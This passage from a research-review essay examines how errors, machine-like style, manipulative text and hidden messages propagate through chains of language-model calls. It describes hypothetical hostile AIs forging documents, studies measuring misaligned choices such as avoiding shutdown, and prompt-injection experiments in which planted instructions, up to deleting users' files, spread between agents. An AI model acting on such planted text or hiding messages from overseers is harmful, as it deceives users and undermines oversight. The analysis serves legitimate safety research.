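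Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, seem to find the opposite, that errors fade as text moves down the chain. They tracked mistakes that models made on their own rather than planting any. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B wrote about ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire, in 500 chains of two or three steps. The score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 at the first step to 0.272 at the third.

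Much of this fall may come from the choice of models. The averages for each model match the averages for each position to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third. GPT-5.3 had the worst score of the three and Llama the best. But position probably matters too, because in separate runs with the order changed, GPT-5.3 scored between 0.326 and 0.338 when it went last, compared with about 0.418 when it went first.

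Later steps also removed some good material. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive steps and found that 35% of the matched claims were corrections, 19% had become less wrong, 21% were errors that persisted, and 7% were errors that got worse. Most of the rest disappeared or became worse through overcorrection. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three steps, even though the chains made fewer unsupported claims.

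These results fit with the other experiments once we consider the information available at each step. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues ran, every model received the original question and all the earlier answers, and could also use its own knowledge of photosynthesis. Singh and Pawar's analyst had no filings, and in the arithmetic chain Claude had no second source to check a wrong number against. The invented borehole survey is much closer to these last two cases, because even extensive general knowledge of dams doesn't show whether anyone drilled at this one.

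A second call can also make a right answer wrong. In one experiment, *Correction and Corruption* gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by Mistral to each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama had solved 419 of them on its own. With Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 wrong answers but got 114 wrong that it had previously got right, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers, made only 10 right answers wrong, and improved from 35% to 85%.

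Llama therefore lost 27% of its right answers when it was given a weaker model's solutions. The rate was probably higher for wrong solutions alone, since some of the solutions were correct and presumably did little harm. Similarly, when Llama revised 357 working computer programs, it broke 28 of them, but it broke 100 when it was also given material from Mistral.

Whether such a call is worth making depends on how good the answers already are. If p is the share of right answers before the call, c the share of wrong answers it repairs and γ the share of right answers it spoils, the call improves accuracy only if

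c > γ × p/(1 − p).

Adding a reviewer to a chain that already works well can easily make it worse. If 75% of reports are good before review, a reviewer does more good than harm only if the share of bad reports they repair is more than three times the share of good reports they spoil. If 95% are good, it must be more than nineteen times as high, so a reviewer who spoils 6% of good reports does net harm even if they repair every bad one.

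### Wrong input and worse work

An earlier error can damage a later step in two ways. The step may do its own job properly but work from false content, as the fourth engineer did. Or the mistakes in its input may lower the quality of its work, even when it doesn't need the false content.

Most experiments mix these together, but Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. In their tasks, a model receives a number, chooses a tool based on whether the number is odd or even, and gets a new number back. The model isn't given the formula that produces the new number. The researchers compared each model's accuracy when its earlier steps were all correct with its accuracy when its own mistakes were left uncorrected.

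On six-step tasks, Llama 3.1 8B made the right call 57% of the time with a correct history and 18% of the time with its own history. Its earlier mistakes reduced its accuracy by a relative 69%, compared with 15% on two-step tasks and 39% on four-step tasks. ALLaM-2 7B, another small model, lost 68% of its accuracy at six steps. The effect was much smaller in stronger models. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19%, and Qwen3.6-27B made no errors in 298 steps.

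When Noorain and colleagues first scored the small models, none of the 869 steps that followed a mistake counted as correct, because a model given a wrong number can't work out what the right one would have been. They therefore scored the same answers again by whether each step did the right thing with the number it had. By this measure, accuracy after a mistake was 15% lower than usual for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% lower for ALLaM. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that most of the damage came from inheriting a wrong number and a smaller part from the models making more errors of their own.

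One reason a mistake can make a predictor's later work worse is author inference, the predictor's implicit estimate of who or what wrote the text it is continuing. Suppose a predictor starts out 95% confident that the author is careful and gets 1% of claims wrong, and gives the remaining 5% to a careless author who gets 20% wrong. It should then expect about 2% of claims to be wrong. If the first claim it reads is clearly wrong, the careless author becomes slightly more likely than the careful one, and the expected error rate rises to about 11%. A second wrong claim in a row raises it to 19%. A good predictor would then write more mistakes, because this author would probably make them.

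In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found an effect of this kind, which they call self-conditioning. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with an assigned number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen fraction were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if the previous total was wrong, so an inherited error couldn't lower the score by itself.

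Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was entirely correct, but they also got worse as the researchers added mistakes. Removing older turns from the history helped. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checking filled up the space available for text and introduced new arithmetic errors.

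By contrast, Qwen3 models set to write out their reasoning before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers in training makes a model less likely to continue a text in the most probable way. They also note that the models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

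If the first explanation is right, chains of predicted humans are at risk, because their operator wants the model to continue the text in a likely way, and that same tendency leads it to follow mistakes with more mistakes. However, Sinha and colleagues showed each model a long record of what were supposedly its own answers, whereas each engineer at the dam is a different person. A colleague's mistake is weaker evidence about the third engineer than the third engineer's own mistake would be, although it might still suggest that the firm is badly run.

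Author inference also depends on mistakes that the predictor can recognise. The invented survey would probably make the engineer seem more thorough instead, because it covers fourteen boreholes. The next report might be excellent otherwise and still rely on the false figure.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the idea that reasoning solves the problem. They tested 11 reasoning models on maths, science, code and puzzle problems, each with one or two wrong solutions written by other models. They told the models to check each solution before producing a new answer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, typically lost 10 to 20 points of accuracy on the maths problems. On hard problems from a 2025 student competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 59% to 21% and GPT-5's from 91% to 85%, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%.

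Telling the models that the draft was wrong usually didn't prevent the loss. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged a draft to be wrong, it did much worse than it would have without the draft. Nemotron models recovered much better in that situation. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error. This helped with wrong drafts but made the model worse at using correct ones.

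The Game of 24 offers a clue about the cause. In this puzzle, players combine four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, so the structure of two attempts can be compared exactly. After seeing a wrong attempt, models produced new ones that resembled it more closely than their unaided attempts did. This looks more like reusing false content in a subtler form, keeping some of the method while rejecting the answer, than like imitating a careless author, who would make all sorts of mistakes.

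Both studies used Qwen3 models, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The tasks also differ in an important way. An old running total doesn't help a model look up the next word, and a reasoning model can ignore it, whereas a wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) also accepts that reasoning removes self-conditioning, but cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models don't recover after taking a wrong turn in conversation. The engineers at the dam read earlier reports to use them, so the results on wrong drafts are probably the better guide.

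### How far planted errors resemble natural ones

When researchers plant an error, they know exactly where it started and what the right answer was. But this method measures only how errors spread, not how often a predictor would invent a borehole survey on its own, and the risk in a chain depends on both.

Planted errors may also be easier to catch than a model's own. Singh and Pawar shifted figures at random, without regard to the rest of the text, and didn't test changes below 5%. A model's own mistakes tend to be ones it rates as plausible in context, and if the next step uses the same predictor, it will likely rate them as plausible too. In this respect, experiments with planted errors probably make correction look easier than it is.

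The problem could grow as models improve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer errors but deeper ones, which they are especially bad at correcting by themselves. However, the results for GPT-5 and Gemini show that stronger models can be much better at resisting other models' errors, though resisting their own could be harder.

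Errors that arise naturally are also hard to locate. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge individual steps in records of AI agents' work. In the longest quarter of these records, the models' ability to find the first error declined more than their ability to judge steps in general. They also tended to miss factual errors that were small or buried in long texts.

In other respects, planted errors are more damaging than natural ones, because researchers usually place them at the start of a chain, in something that every later step needs. Natural errors can come too late to spread. On the four-step tasks set by Noorain and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B seemed almost unaffected by its own mistakes, but this was because most of its few errors came at the last step. On six-step tasks, there were more later steps for errors to affect, and a loss appeared.

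Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed agents. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled it, as did 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. These figures are rough because the researchers classified the failures by hand and counted cases where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, which can happen for other reasons.

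The fault at the dam also differs from most planted errors because there is no correct version to compare it with. When Singh and Pawar altered a company's costs, the filings still contained the correct figure. The dam survey never took place, so to expose it, a checker has to establish that no record of it exists. That requires a complete set of records, which only the first engineer at the dam saw.

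## A step predicted as the work of an AI author

An accurate report can also contaminate a chain. Suppose the second engineer at the dam writes a report that gets everything right, including the friction coefficient of 0.6, but opens by praising the question, puts every finding in a bulleted list and closes with an offer to expand on any section. Many readers would guess that a chatbot wrote it, and a good predictor would treat that as likely too. In the third call, the model predicts the next document in a folder where the last one looks machine-written, and the most likely next document may be machine-written as well.

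Checking the second report against the records won't reveal this fault, because every claim in it is true. The replacement test still works if someone rewrites the report in an engineer's voice without changing any facts. If the later steps then improve, the damage came from the report's apparent author.

### How a predictor infers an author

Training a language model to predict text can also teach it to infer the author, even if no one asks for this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that a speaker's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so inferring them makes that speaker's text easier to predict.

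In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small language model on them. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. The inferred author also affected what the model wrote next. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the model wrote A-type statements 89% of the time.

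*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group authors with shared features into personas, and then predict that an author will behave like the rest of the group in new situations. If this is right, a few chatbot-like phrases could lead the predictor to draw on whatever its training text contained about AIs, including things the report never mentions.

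### Five suspicious passages

Suppose a predictor starts with a 1% probability that an AI wrote the document. It then reads several passages, each three times as likely if the author is an AI as if the author is human. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and by Bayes' rule each passage multiplies them by three.

| AI-like passages read | Odds of an AI author | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% |
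| 1 | 3 : 99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9 : 99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27 : 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 : 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 : 99 | 71% |

The starting probability matters a lot. If it were 20%, two passages would be enough to raise it to 69%. Hubinger and colleagues expected the starting probability to rise as AI systems wrote more of the internet.

But the table probably overstates the probability, because it treats the passages as independent evidence. Suppose that AIs always write this way, and that a third of human engineers always do too. The first passage is then three times as likely from an AI, as before. The next four add no evidence, because anyone who wrote the first passage this way would write the others the same way. After five passages, the probability is still 3%. In real cases it should be between 3% and 71%, depending on how much the passages have in common.

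The engineers are also supposed to be different people, so a human could write the third report even if an AI wrote the second. Suppose the third author is an AI 80% of the time if the second one is, and 1% of the time otherwise. If the probability that an AI wrote the second report is 71%, the probability for the third is 57%. If the 80% is replaced with 10%, perhaps because the firm lets only one employee use a chatbot, the probability for the third is about 7%.

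There is another reason to doubt that a predictor's own output would move it up this table. If it chooses words in proportion to its probabilities, its estimate of the probability that the author is an AI can't rise on average as it writes, because an estimate that would rise on average should have been higher to begin with. Starting from 1%, the estimate can reach 71% in at most about 1.4% of runs. A perfect predictor would therefore rarely drift into writing as an AI, although it would tend to continue once it had. Real predictors are at more risk, because when they write as a human they may leave signs of machine origin that they can detect but can't avoid.

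A predictor with fixed weights has no memory between calls, so removing the five passages from the input returns the next call to the starting probability of 1%. The operator also has to remove any text those passages influenced. If the third report picked up the second one's habits, deleting only the second leaves some of the evidence in place.

### The argument against feeding output back

The warning from Hubinger and colleagues about chains doesn't depend on style. It depends on how improbable the input is.

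Say an operator asks for a year of predicted research and then presents it in the next call as research that exists today. A year of research appearing overnight is less likely than the same research appearing over a year, so the second input is less probable than the first. Repeating this makes the next input even less probable. The limit on drift doesn't help, because the operator has put the text in a context where the predictor would have given it a low probability.

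Meanwhile, the probability of a hidden AI that forges documents stays roughly constant. With the earlier figures of one in 10,000 for the forger and one in 20 for humans producing each input, the probability of the human explanation falls to one in 8,000 after three inputs, roughly level with the forger. After four, the forger is 16 times as likely as the human explanation.

Hubinger and colleagues note that the model should eventually predict, correctly, that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. They still consider this dangerous, because the most likely such model might not be safe.

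The argument is sound if its premises hold, but a chain doesn't have to compress time. In the dam example, the second report can be dated March and the third April, which is normal for colleagues writing about dams. The dates can't advance forever, though, because a predicted world further in the future is more likely to contain a powerful AI. A chain of six engineers needs a few months at most. A chain meant to produce decades of research has to either compress the time or let the dates advance by decades, and this is the kind of chain that worries Hubinger and colleagues. They prefer separate runs in parallel.

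Another worry is that the model might come to predict itself. Some answers are better than others when it predicts what an engineer would write about water pressure, but if it predicts what it will write next, whatever it writes is correct. Many different outputs are then valid predictions, so it is very hard to guarantee anything about which one the operator gets.

For this to happen, the predictor has to be better at spotting its own text than at writing text that passes for real. Hubinger and colleagues think this is likely, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. A computer can quickly verify the factors of a huge number by multiplying them, even if it can't find them itself. Similarly, a predictor might notice that a drilling log looks wrong without being able to write a convincing one.

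Ideally, the model learns to continue any text as though it had appeared on the internet, wherever it came from. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but uncertain. They class self-prediction as a minor challenge because a model that only predicts itself is useless and AI companies will have to fix the problem anyway.

They are more worried about predictions that affect whether they come true. If traders sell because a model forecasts that a share price will fall, the price falls. Such a forecast is a fixed point, meaning that making it produces a world that matches it. There can be several fixed points, and a model that searches for them might favour those that make the world easy to predict, whether or not they are good for anyone.

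In a chain, a model with goals of its own might choose early outputs that make later ones easier to predict. For example, the second engineer's report could turn the dam into a textbook case, because textbook cases have predictable analyses. But beyond predicting each step well, the model would have to care about later predictions or be unsure which step it is performing. Training on historical text neither encourages nor discourages this behavior, because the model's predictions never affected that text. The fixed-point worry is therefore considerably more speculative than the worry about author inference.

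### When the outputs become training data

All of this can happen in a chain that only passes text along, but some procedures also train the model on the chain's output. In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with the model's help, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. The improved model then helps the person in the next round, and so on.

Training on model-written answers changes the model's weights, so deleting a bad document no longer restores the starting probability. The training also teaches the model that text of this kind comes from AIs, which in the Bayes example would raise the 1% for every later call. Hubinger and colleagues add that such training resembles pre-training less than training on more ordinary documents would, so there is less reason to expect the model to remain the same kind of predictor.

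One bad prediction could then corrupt the whole procedure. Suppose a model partway through starts predicting the output of a hostile superintelligence. Other models may be predicting where the training will end up, and their predictions would now have to account for the hostile AI. The fault can spread directly to every model that predicts the final result, without passing from answer to answer up a tree.

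However, the same researchers also argue that amplification might work. If the model predicts what amplification will eventually produce, they say, this should be no worse than carrying out the amplification, because it only brings forward a result that was coming anyway. Whether the prediction is safe then depends on whether amplification is safe.

They see two ways for this to fail. The model might predict something other than the real result, such as a hostile AI pretending to take part in amplification. Or its early predictions might change the outcome of the training.

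The second problem would disappear if people always divided questions into strictly simpler ones. A person who asks for 351 × 5000 and 351 × 19 will eventually reach sums with only one right answer, so the procedure has only one fixed point. But if a person asks a copy, "What would you recommend?", and the copy passes the same question on, then "raise the water" and "don't raise the water" are both consistent answers. The question doesn't favor either answer, so the early predictions determine which one the procedure reaches. People won't reliably avoid every such loop, and real training stops after a finite number of rounds, so several end points remain possible.

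This is a reasonable defence of an ideal version of amplification, but a much weaker defence of a practical one, because it requires the questions to form a clean hierarchy and the predictor to expect an honest result. If an operator doubts either condition, it seems much safer to pass text along without training on it.

### What an AI author would write

An AI author isn't necessarily harmful. It could be a chatbot that drafts an engineer's emails or a hidden superintelligence, and evidence for one can be evidence against the other. For example, praise for the question and a bulleted list suggest a chatbot, but a hostile AI trying to pass for a dam engineer would presumably avoid both. The five passages in the Bayes example therefore mostly raise the probability of an ordinary assistant, while the improbability argument raises the probability of an AI posing as the engineer.

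An ordinary assistant could still lower the quality of the answer, though this is much less frightening than a forger. The operator wanted to know what a cautious engineer with thirty years on dams would recommend, and may instead get generic advice to consult one.

A language model's predictions about an AI also depend on what the model's training text says about AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The results below are from before any post-training.

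| Training text | Misaligned choices | On topics the added documents didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

This is close to a direct measurement of how a model predicts an AI would act. A model trained on ordinary web text predicts bad behaviour, but a small amount of new training material changes that prediction enormously. Part of the difference survived post-training. With a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary one after post-training.

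The models were small, and choosing between two listed actions is very different from writing a report on water pressure. Still, the results are evidence against treating an AI author as harmful by definition, and they suggest something developers can do about the problem.

Context can still lead a model to predict a worse character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example from stories about AI takeover. The researchers think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. More likely, the model supplied the kind of secret that AIs in its training text tend to have. An upstream report that hints at a hidden agenda could have a similar effect even if its engineering is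 flawless.

### Whether models notice machine-written text

Hubinger and colleagues had one sample to support the idea that models recognize AI-written text. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse that ended by naming "an AI writer" as its author. When they asked for the author at the start instead, the model named somebody called Sophia. This suggests that the article's prose had made the model more likely to predict an AI author.

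This was always weak evidence. The model's post-training may have taught it to call itself an AI. A byline at the end of an article may also be more common when the author is a machine. When the researchers later reran the same prompt, they got different text. Later experiments have tested more models, with mixed results.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found almost no self-recognition in language models. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then judged texts from all ten. When asked which model had written a text, they were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, they averaged 82% accuracy on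 short texts and 72% on longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

But the test contained no human writing, so a model could assign 100% probability to machine authorship for every text and still fail completely. Author inference in a chain only requires the predictor to distinguish machine writing from human writing. The answers may also understate what the models can detect. In one case GPT-5 leaned towards "no", reasoning that it was a bad idea to claim authorship without certainty. In another it ruled out GPT-5 as a candidate, reasoning that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet.

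A test that did include human text gave very different results. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct about 30 one-sentence news summaries from each of several sources and asked whether it had written them. The average probability it gave to having written a summary was 85–88% for its own and almost zero for those written by people. It was similarly confident that it had written summaries that actually came from its base model. So it seems to be separating text it might have written from text it wouldn't have, which is closer to what matters in a chain.

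The model identified 89% of its text as its own when it had written as a librarian, but only 5% when it had written as a pirate. The professor and academic characters were also close to the default Assistant. G. didn't test engineers, but they are probably more like professors than pirates, so an assistant told to write as a dam engineer may well produce text that still reads like an assistant's.

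G. interprets the results as an implicit version of the odds calculation in the Bayes example. When the model plays a distinctive character, its answer depends on how much better that character predicts the text than the Assistant does. The evidence is correlational. For characters left out of the analysis, predicted and actual answers had a correlation of 0.47. This is decent support for the idea that models weigh possible authors, but not for any particular set of numbers.

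The signals may be present even when a model gives the wrong answer or isn't asked. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) looked for them in models' internal activations, using thousands of news articles with human-written summaries for comparison, and found them throughout the network.

### Base models seem to notice much less

The self-prediction worry concerns pure predictors, but most of the evidence for self-recognition comes from assistants. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared the two kinds of model using entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words and is low when the model is confident. They gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers that it and four other models had written to the same 20 questions. Its entropy was clearly lower on its own answers. The base version of Llama showed almost no difference on the same texts.

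The researchers repeated the comparison with five assistants, and each was most confident on its own text. This remained true when they told all five to write as pirates or scientists. The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

OLMo-3's developers release versions from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when the effect appears. The base model didn't have it. After the first stage of post-training, the model was more confident on its own text only when that text appeared as the Assistant's reply. After the next stage, the effect extended to text outside the Assistant's reply. This matters for chains because the third step receives the second engineer's report as material to read. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which a small Llama assistant recognised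 its own writing across several tasks and its base model did poorly.

So self-recognition looks weakest in base models, the ones the original argument was about. This is encouraging for anyone building a chain from a base model, but it isn't conclusive, because entropy measures confidence, and a base model might infer that an AI wrote something without becoming more confident about the next word. None of these comparisons measured how much more likely a base model is to predict the next report as an AI's work after reading a machine-written one, which matters most to someone building a chain. G. and Lindsey also note that their models were well behind the best available, and that they don't know what happens when a model's own text alternates with other material.

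One way models recognise their own output probably doesn't carry over to chains. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models can check words against what they had intended to write, and so tell their own words from ones someone has inserted. G. and Lindsey found something similar, and they could make a model disown its own freely written answer by altering the stored intention. But a new call has no record of what an earlier call intended, so the third step has to judge the second report by its contents and style.

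### Whether an assistant is still predicting a character

If a chain runs on assistants, the probability of an AI author is high before the model reads anything, so upstream text can mostly change which AI it predicts as the author. This assumes that an assistant is still a predictor writing a character, as Marks and colleagues argue.

Some evidence for this view comes from training that never mentions the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training models on third-person stories about human characters, after which the Assistant took on some of the characters' traits. In one case, friendly and helpful characters talked about crows in response to a trigger, and the Assistant picked up the habit. This makes sense if the model represents the Assistant much as it represents people in stories.

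A model can also drift out of the Assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked Llama 3.3 70B through a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, and the model's internal state moved steadily away from the Assistant. In a chain, upstream text could presumably cause a similar drift, either towards the predicted engineer or towards something less useful.

Other results don't fit a pure predictor. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a human user flips a coin to choose a task for Claude. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, heads and tails should have been equally likely, but it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model stayed near 50%.

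Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. They are unsure whether the character view will still hold after much more reinforcement learning, a question one of their readers singled out as especially important. They hadn't found the character view a worse guide during 2025, when this kind of training grew substantially.

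Whatever the explanation, the coin test counts against using an assistant as a stand-in for a person. The human in the message had no control over the coin, yet the Assistant's preferences still decided how it landed. An assistant writing as the sixth engineer, who can choose what to recommend, could lean towards the recommendation the Assistant prefers even if all five earlier reports look human-written.

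## Manipulative text and hidden messages

Manipulative text influences its reader by means other than good reasons. Suppose the second engineer at the dam gets every fact right and writes like an engineer, but also mentions that the owner is losing patience, praises the reader's practical judgement, and calls the last engineer who asked for more tests timid. None of these remarks bears on whether the rock will hold.

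A hidden message is content that an ordinary reader doesn't notice but that can affect a later step, such as a choice of synonyms that makes the predictor more likely to write an approval.

To spread, either kind of text has to affect its reader, and the reader has to pass it on. One can happen without the other. If the flattery persuades the third engineer to round the water pressure down, but the third report contains only pressures, the fourth engineer gets the wrong number as an ordinary false claim, without the flattery. An engineer unmoved by the remark about timidity might still quote it as an example of bad manners, and the next reader might be swayed by it.

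### Phrases, arguments and intuitions

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described what he called security amplification, the problem of using a system that behaves well on most inputs to build one whose bad inputs are harder to find. If finding a bad input is exponentially hard, nobody should run into one in practice. Christiano examined three weaknesses that a person, or a model imitating a person, might have.

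One danger Christiano describes is a magic phrase that makes readers fail badly whenever they see it. He uses "not playing solitaire" as a stand-in. In a worse version, thinking of the phrase is enough, so a reader who has reached "not playing so" might guess the ending and fail before reading it. Readers can't avoid a phrase they don't know is dangerous, but behaving a little randomly makes it hard for an outsider to force any particular unusual wording on them. If the phrase is as common as "one more", Christiano thinks the reader was never secure enough to begin with.

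A magic phrase would be unlikely to survive the chain of reports at the dam, because each engineer writes a new report in new words. It would be more likely to survive if it were disguised as something engineers copy exactly, such as a place name or a part number.

An unreasonably compelling argument can spread more easily. Christiano imagines someone whose beliefs usually get more accurate when they hear other people's arguments, but whom a much more powerful intelligence could convince of almost anything. By his test, the person has gone wrong if fully understanding how they evaluated the argument would make them think they shouldn't have been persuaded. An argument might pass that review, a review of the review, and so on forever. Christiano found it very hard to think of a plainly wrong argument that would do this, and suspected that an argument that kept passing might be convincing for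 good reasons.

That may be right for someone who does all the reviewing, but an engineer with a report to finish usually just writes down the conclusion. Rewriting doesn't protect the next reader, because someone who believes an argument can restate it in their own words and may well improve it.

The remaining weakness is a broken intuition. People make some judgements within seconds and can't explain them further. Most of these may be sound and a few terrible. For example, a person considering a thought experiment about simulations and torture might panic and answer irrationally. An adversary could arrange a problem so that the answer depends on one of the terrible judgements. At the dam, that judgement might be the sixth engineer's feeling about whether a safety factor of 1.1 is enough. A broken intuition can contaminate the chain without spreading, because the next reader gets a verdict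 with no reasoning to check.

A faithful predictor of humans has all of these weaknesses, because lacking them would make its predictions worse. If seven in ten engineers would give in to an appeal, a predictor that always wrote a refusal would be wrong seven times in ten. Making the predictor more accurate therefore doesn't remove these weaknesses. Real predictors also have weaknesses from training that no human shares, and Christiano noted that his approach would remove only the human ones.

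### Whether human thinking produces such texts

David Udell applied the worry to HCH by asking what would happen if someone in the tree met an adversarial question, meaning one that changes their goals so much that they stop answering in good faith. They could then slant the answers they send up. Ideological arguments have done this to people. A credible threat might do it too, such as a computer-generated proof that somebody will simulate and torture the researcher unless they comply. Almost all short strings of text have never been read, so a few of them might affect a human brain in unexpected ways.

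Udell still thought the problem was tractable. People have been thinking and writing for a very long time and have produced few texts that overturn a careful reader's goals, so human thinking seems to be an inefficient way of finding them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a computer searching through every possible string. Udell therefore proposed forbidding the people in HCH to run such searches and letting them decline dangerous questions. A well-chosen researcher, warned in advance, should be able to cope with mere ideology.

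Udell had said that converting someone in 280 characters is much harder than converting them with a book. One commenter on the post replied that the first 280 characters only have to get the reader to ask a question whose answer continues the conversion. This seems a serious problem for a tree, which exists to answer follow-up questions.

The same commenter doubted that HCH would be honest just because the person it copies is. Someone who wouldn't do a thing now might do it if they had a trillion dollars. And a good researcher asked for the capital of France would answer "42" if they knew that this answer would save the world and any other would doom it. So manipulation needn't start with bad values. The fifth engineer might exaggerate for everyone's benefit, sure that the dam will fail in an earthquake and that the owner ignores technical arguments.

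Another commenter raised the possibility that a hostile AI outside the tree could search for a message that looks innocent but causes trouble once HCH processes it, even if nobody inside HCH runs a search. Udell answered that the post assumed no such adversary had access yet. That is a large assumption for most practical chains. At the dam, anyone who can slip a document into the owner's records can put text in front of the first engineer.

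A third commenter thought adversaries were mostly a distraction. Texts built to break a reader are almost impossible to eliminate, but they probably won't turn up unless something powerful is looking for them. Attractors, which reproduce themselves through ordinary human habits, can arise without an adversary. They should also be easier to remove by changing the set-up. Udell agreed.

Udell's argument from history is a good reason for some optimism about chains of predicted humans, since each step imitates people. But it covers only the sort of text that people ordinarily write. An operator who selects reports for persuasiveness can unintentionally end up with a different sort, even though a person might have written each report. Suppose that one predicted report in 1,000 is convincing for bad reasons and that such a report is always more convincing than the rest. An operator who takes the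 first report has a 0.1% chance of getting a bad one. An operator who generates 500 and keeps the most convincing has a chance of 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

### Instructions that spread between models

There is now decent evidence that text planted in one model's input can spread to others. Most of it concerns AI agents, models that act on their own, for example by editing files and sending messages. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) describes earlier work by Lee and Tiwari in which instructions from one compromised agent spread through a network like an epidemic.

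*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in more detail. In one setting, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one agent a cause to promote and allowed it only to message the others. The causes were whale welfare, AI welfare, the dominance of one country and AI dominance over humans. An agent counted as converted only if it clearly advocated the cause in its own memory file at the end.

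The two benign causes spread more readily than the two harmful ones. Support for AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Adoption was also low when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convert the rest.

The other setting is closer to a chain. Two agents meet, exchange messages and then lose all memory of the conversation except what they have written to files. The agent that received the planted text then meets a new agent. Here the planted text contained instructions for a specific action, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a file to deleting a user's files. An automated search had refined the wording over many attempts. The table shows how often the text passed from one agent to the other in a single meeting, with separate figures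 for the two things it needs to do.

| Who carried the text | Passed it on | New agent adopted it, if passed on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| A later agent, with the text in its standing instructions | 77% | 71% | 55% |
| A later agent, with the text in some other file | 32% | about 54% | 17% |

Agents that had stored the text in an ordinary file mostly failed to pass it on, because they overlooked or dismissed it when they started up for the next meeting. Since 88% of the later carriers had the text in their standing instructions, the average success rate was about 50% and stayed roughly constant from one meeting to the next.

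If planted text has a 50% chance of passing from one agent to the next, it spreads through a network when each carrier meets more than two new agents. In a chain, it dies out because each carrier passes its report to only one other agent. If the second engineer's report contained such a text, it would survive all four hand-offs to the sixth about 6% of the time. The text can spread more easily in HCH, because a person can include it in questions to several helpers. With five helpers, each carrier would produce an average of 2.5 more at the next level down.

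Messages can also change as they spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four causes through up to ten meetings and found that many texts lost their original content but spread just as well. A text about the dominance of the United States turned into a concern for the operating system the agents were running on. Some texts kept their content, often because they led agents to copy them word for word. The rest behaved like an attractor, in which agents keep passing on a message after its original content is gone.

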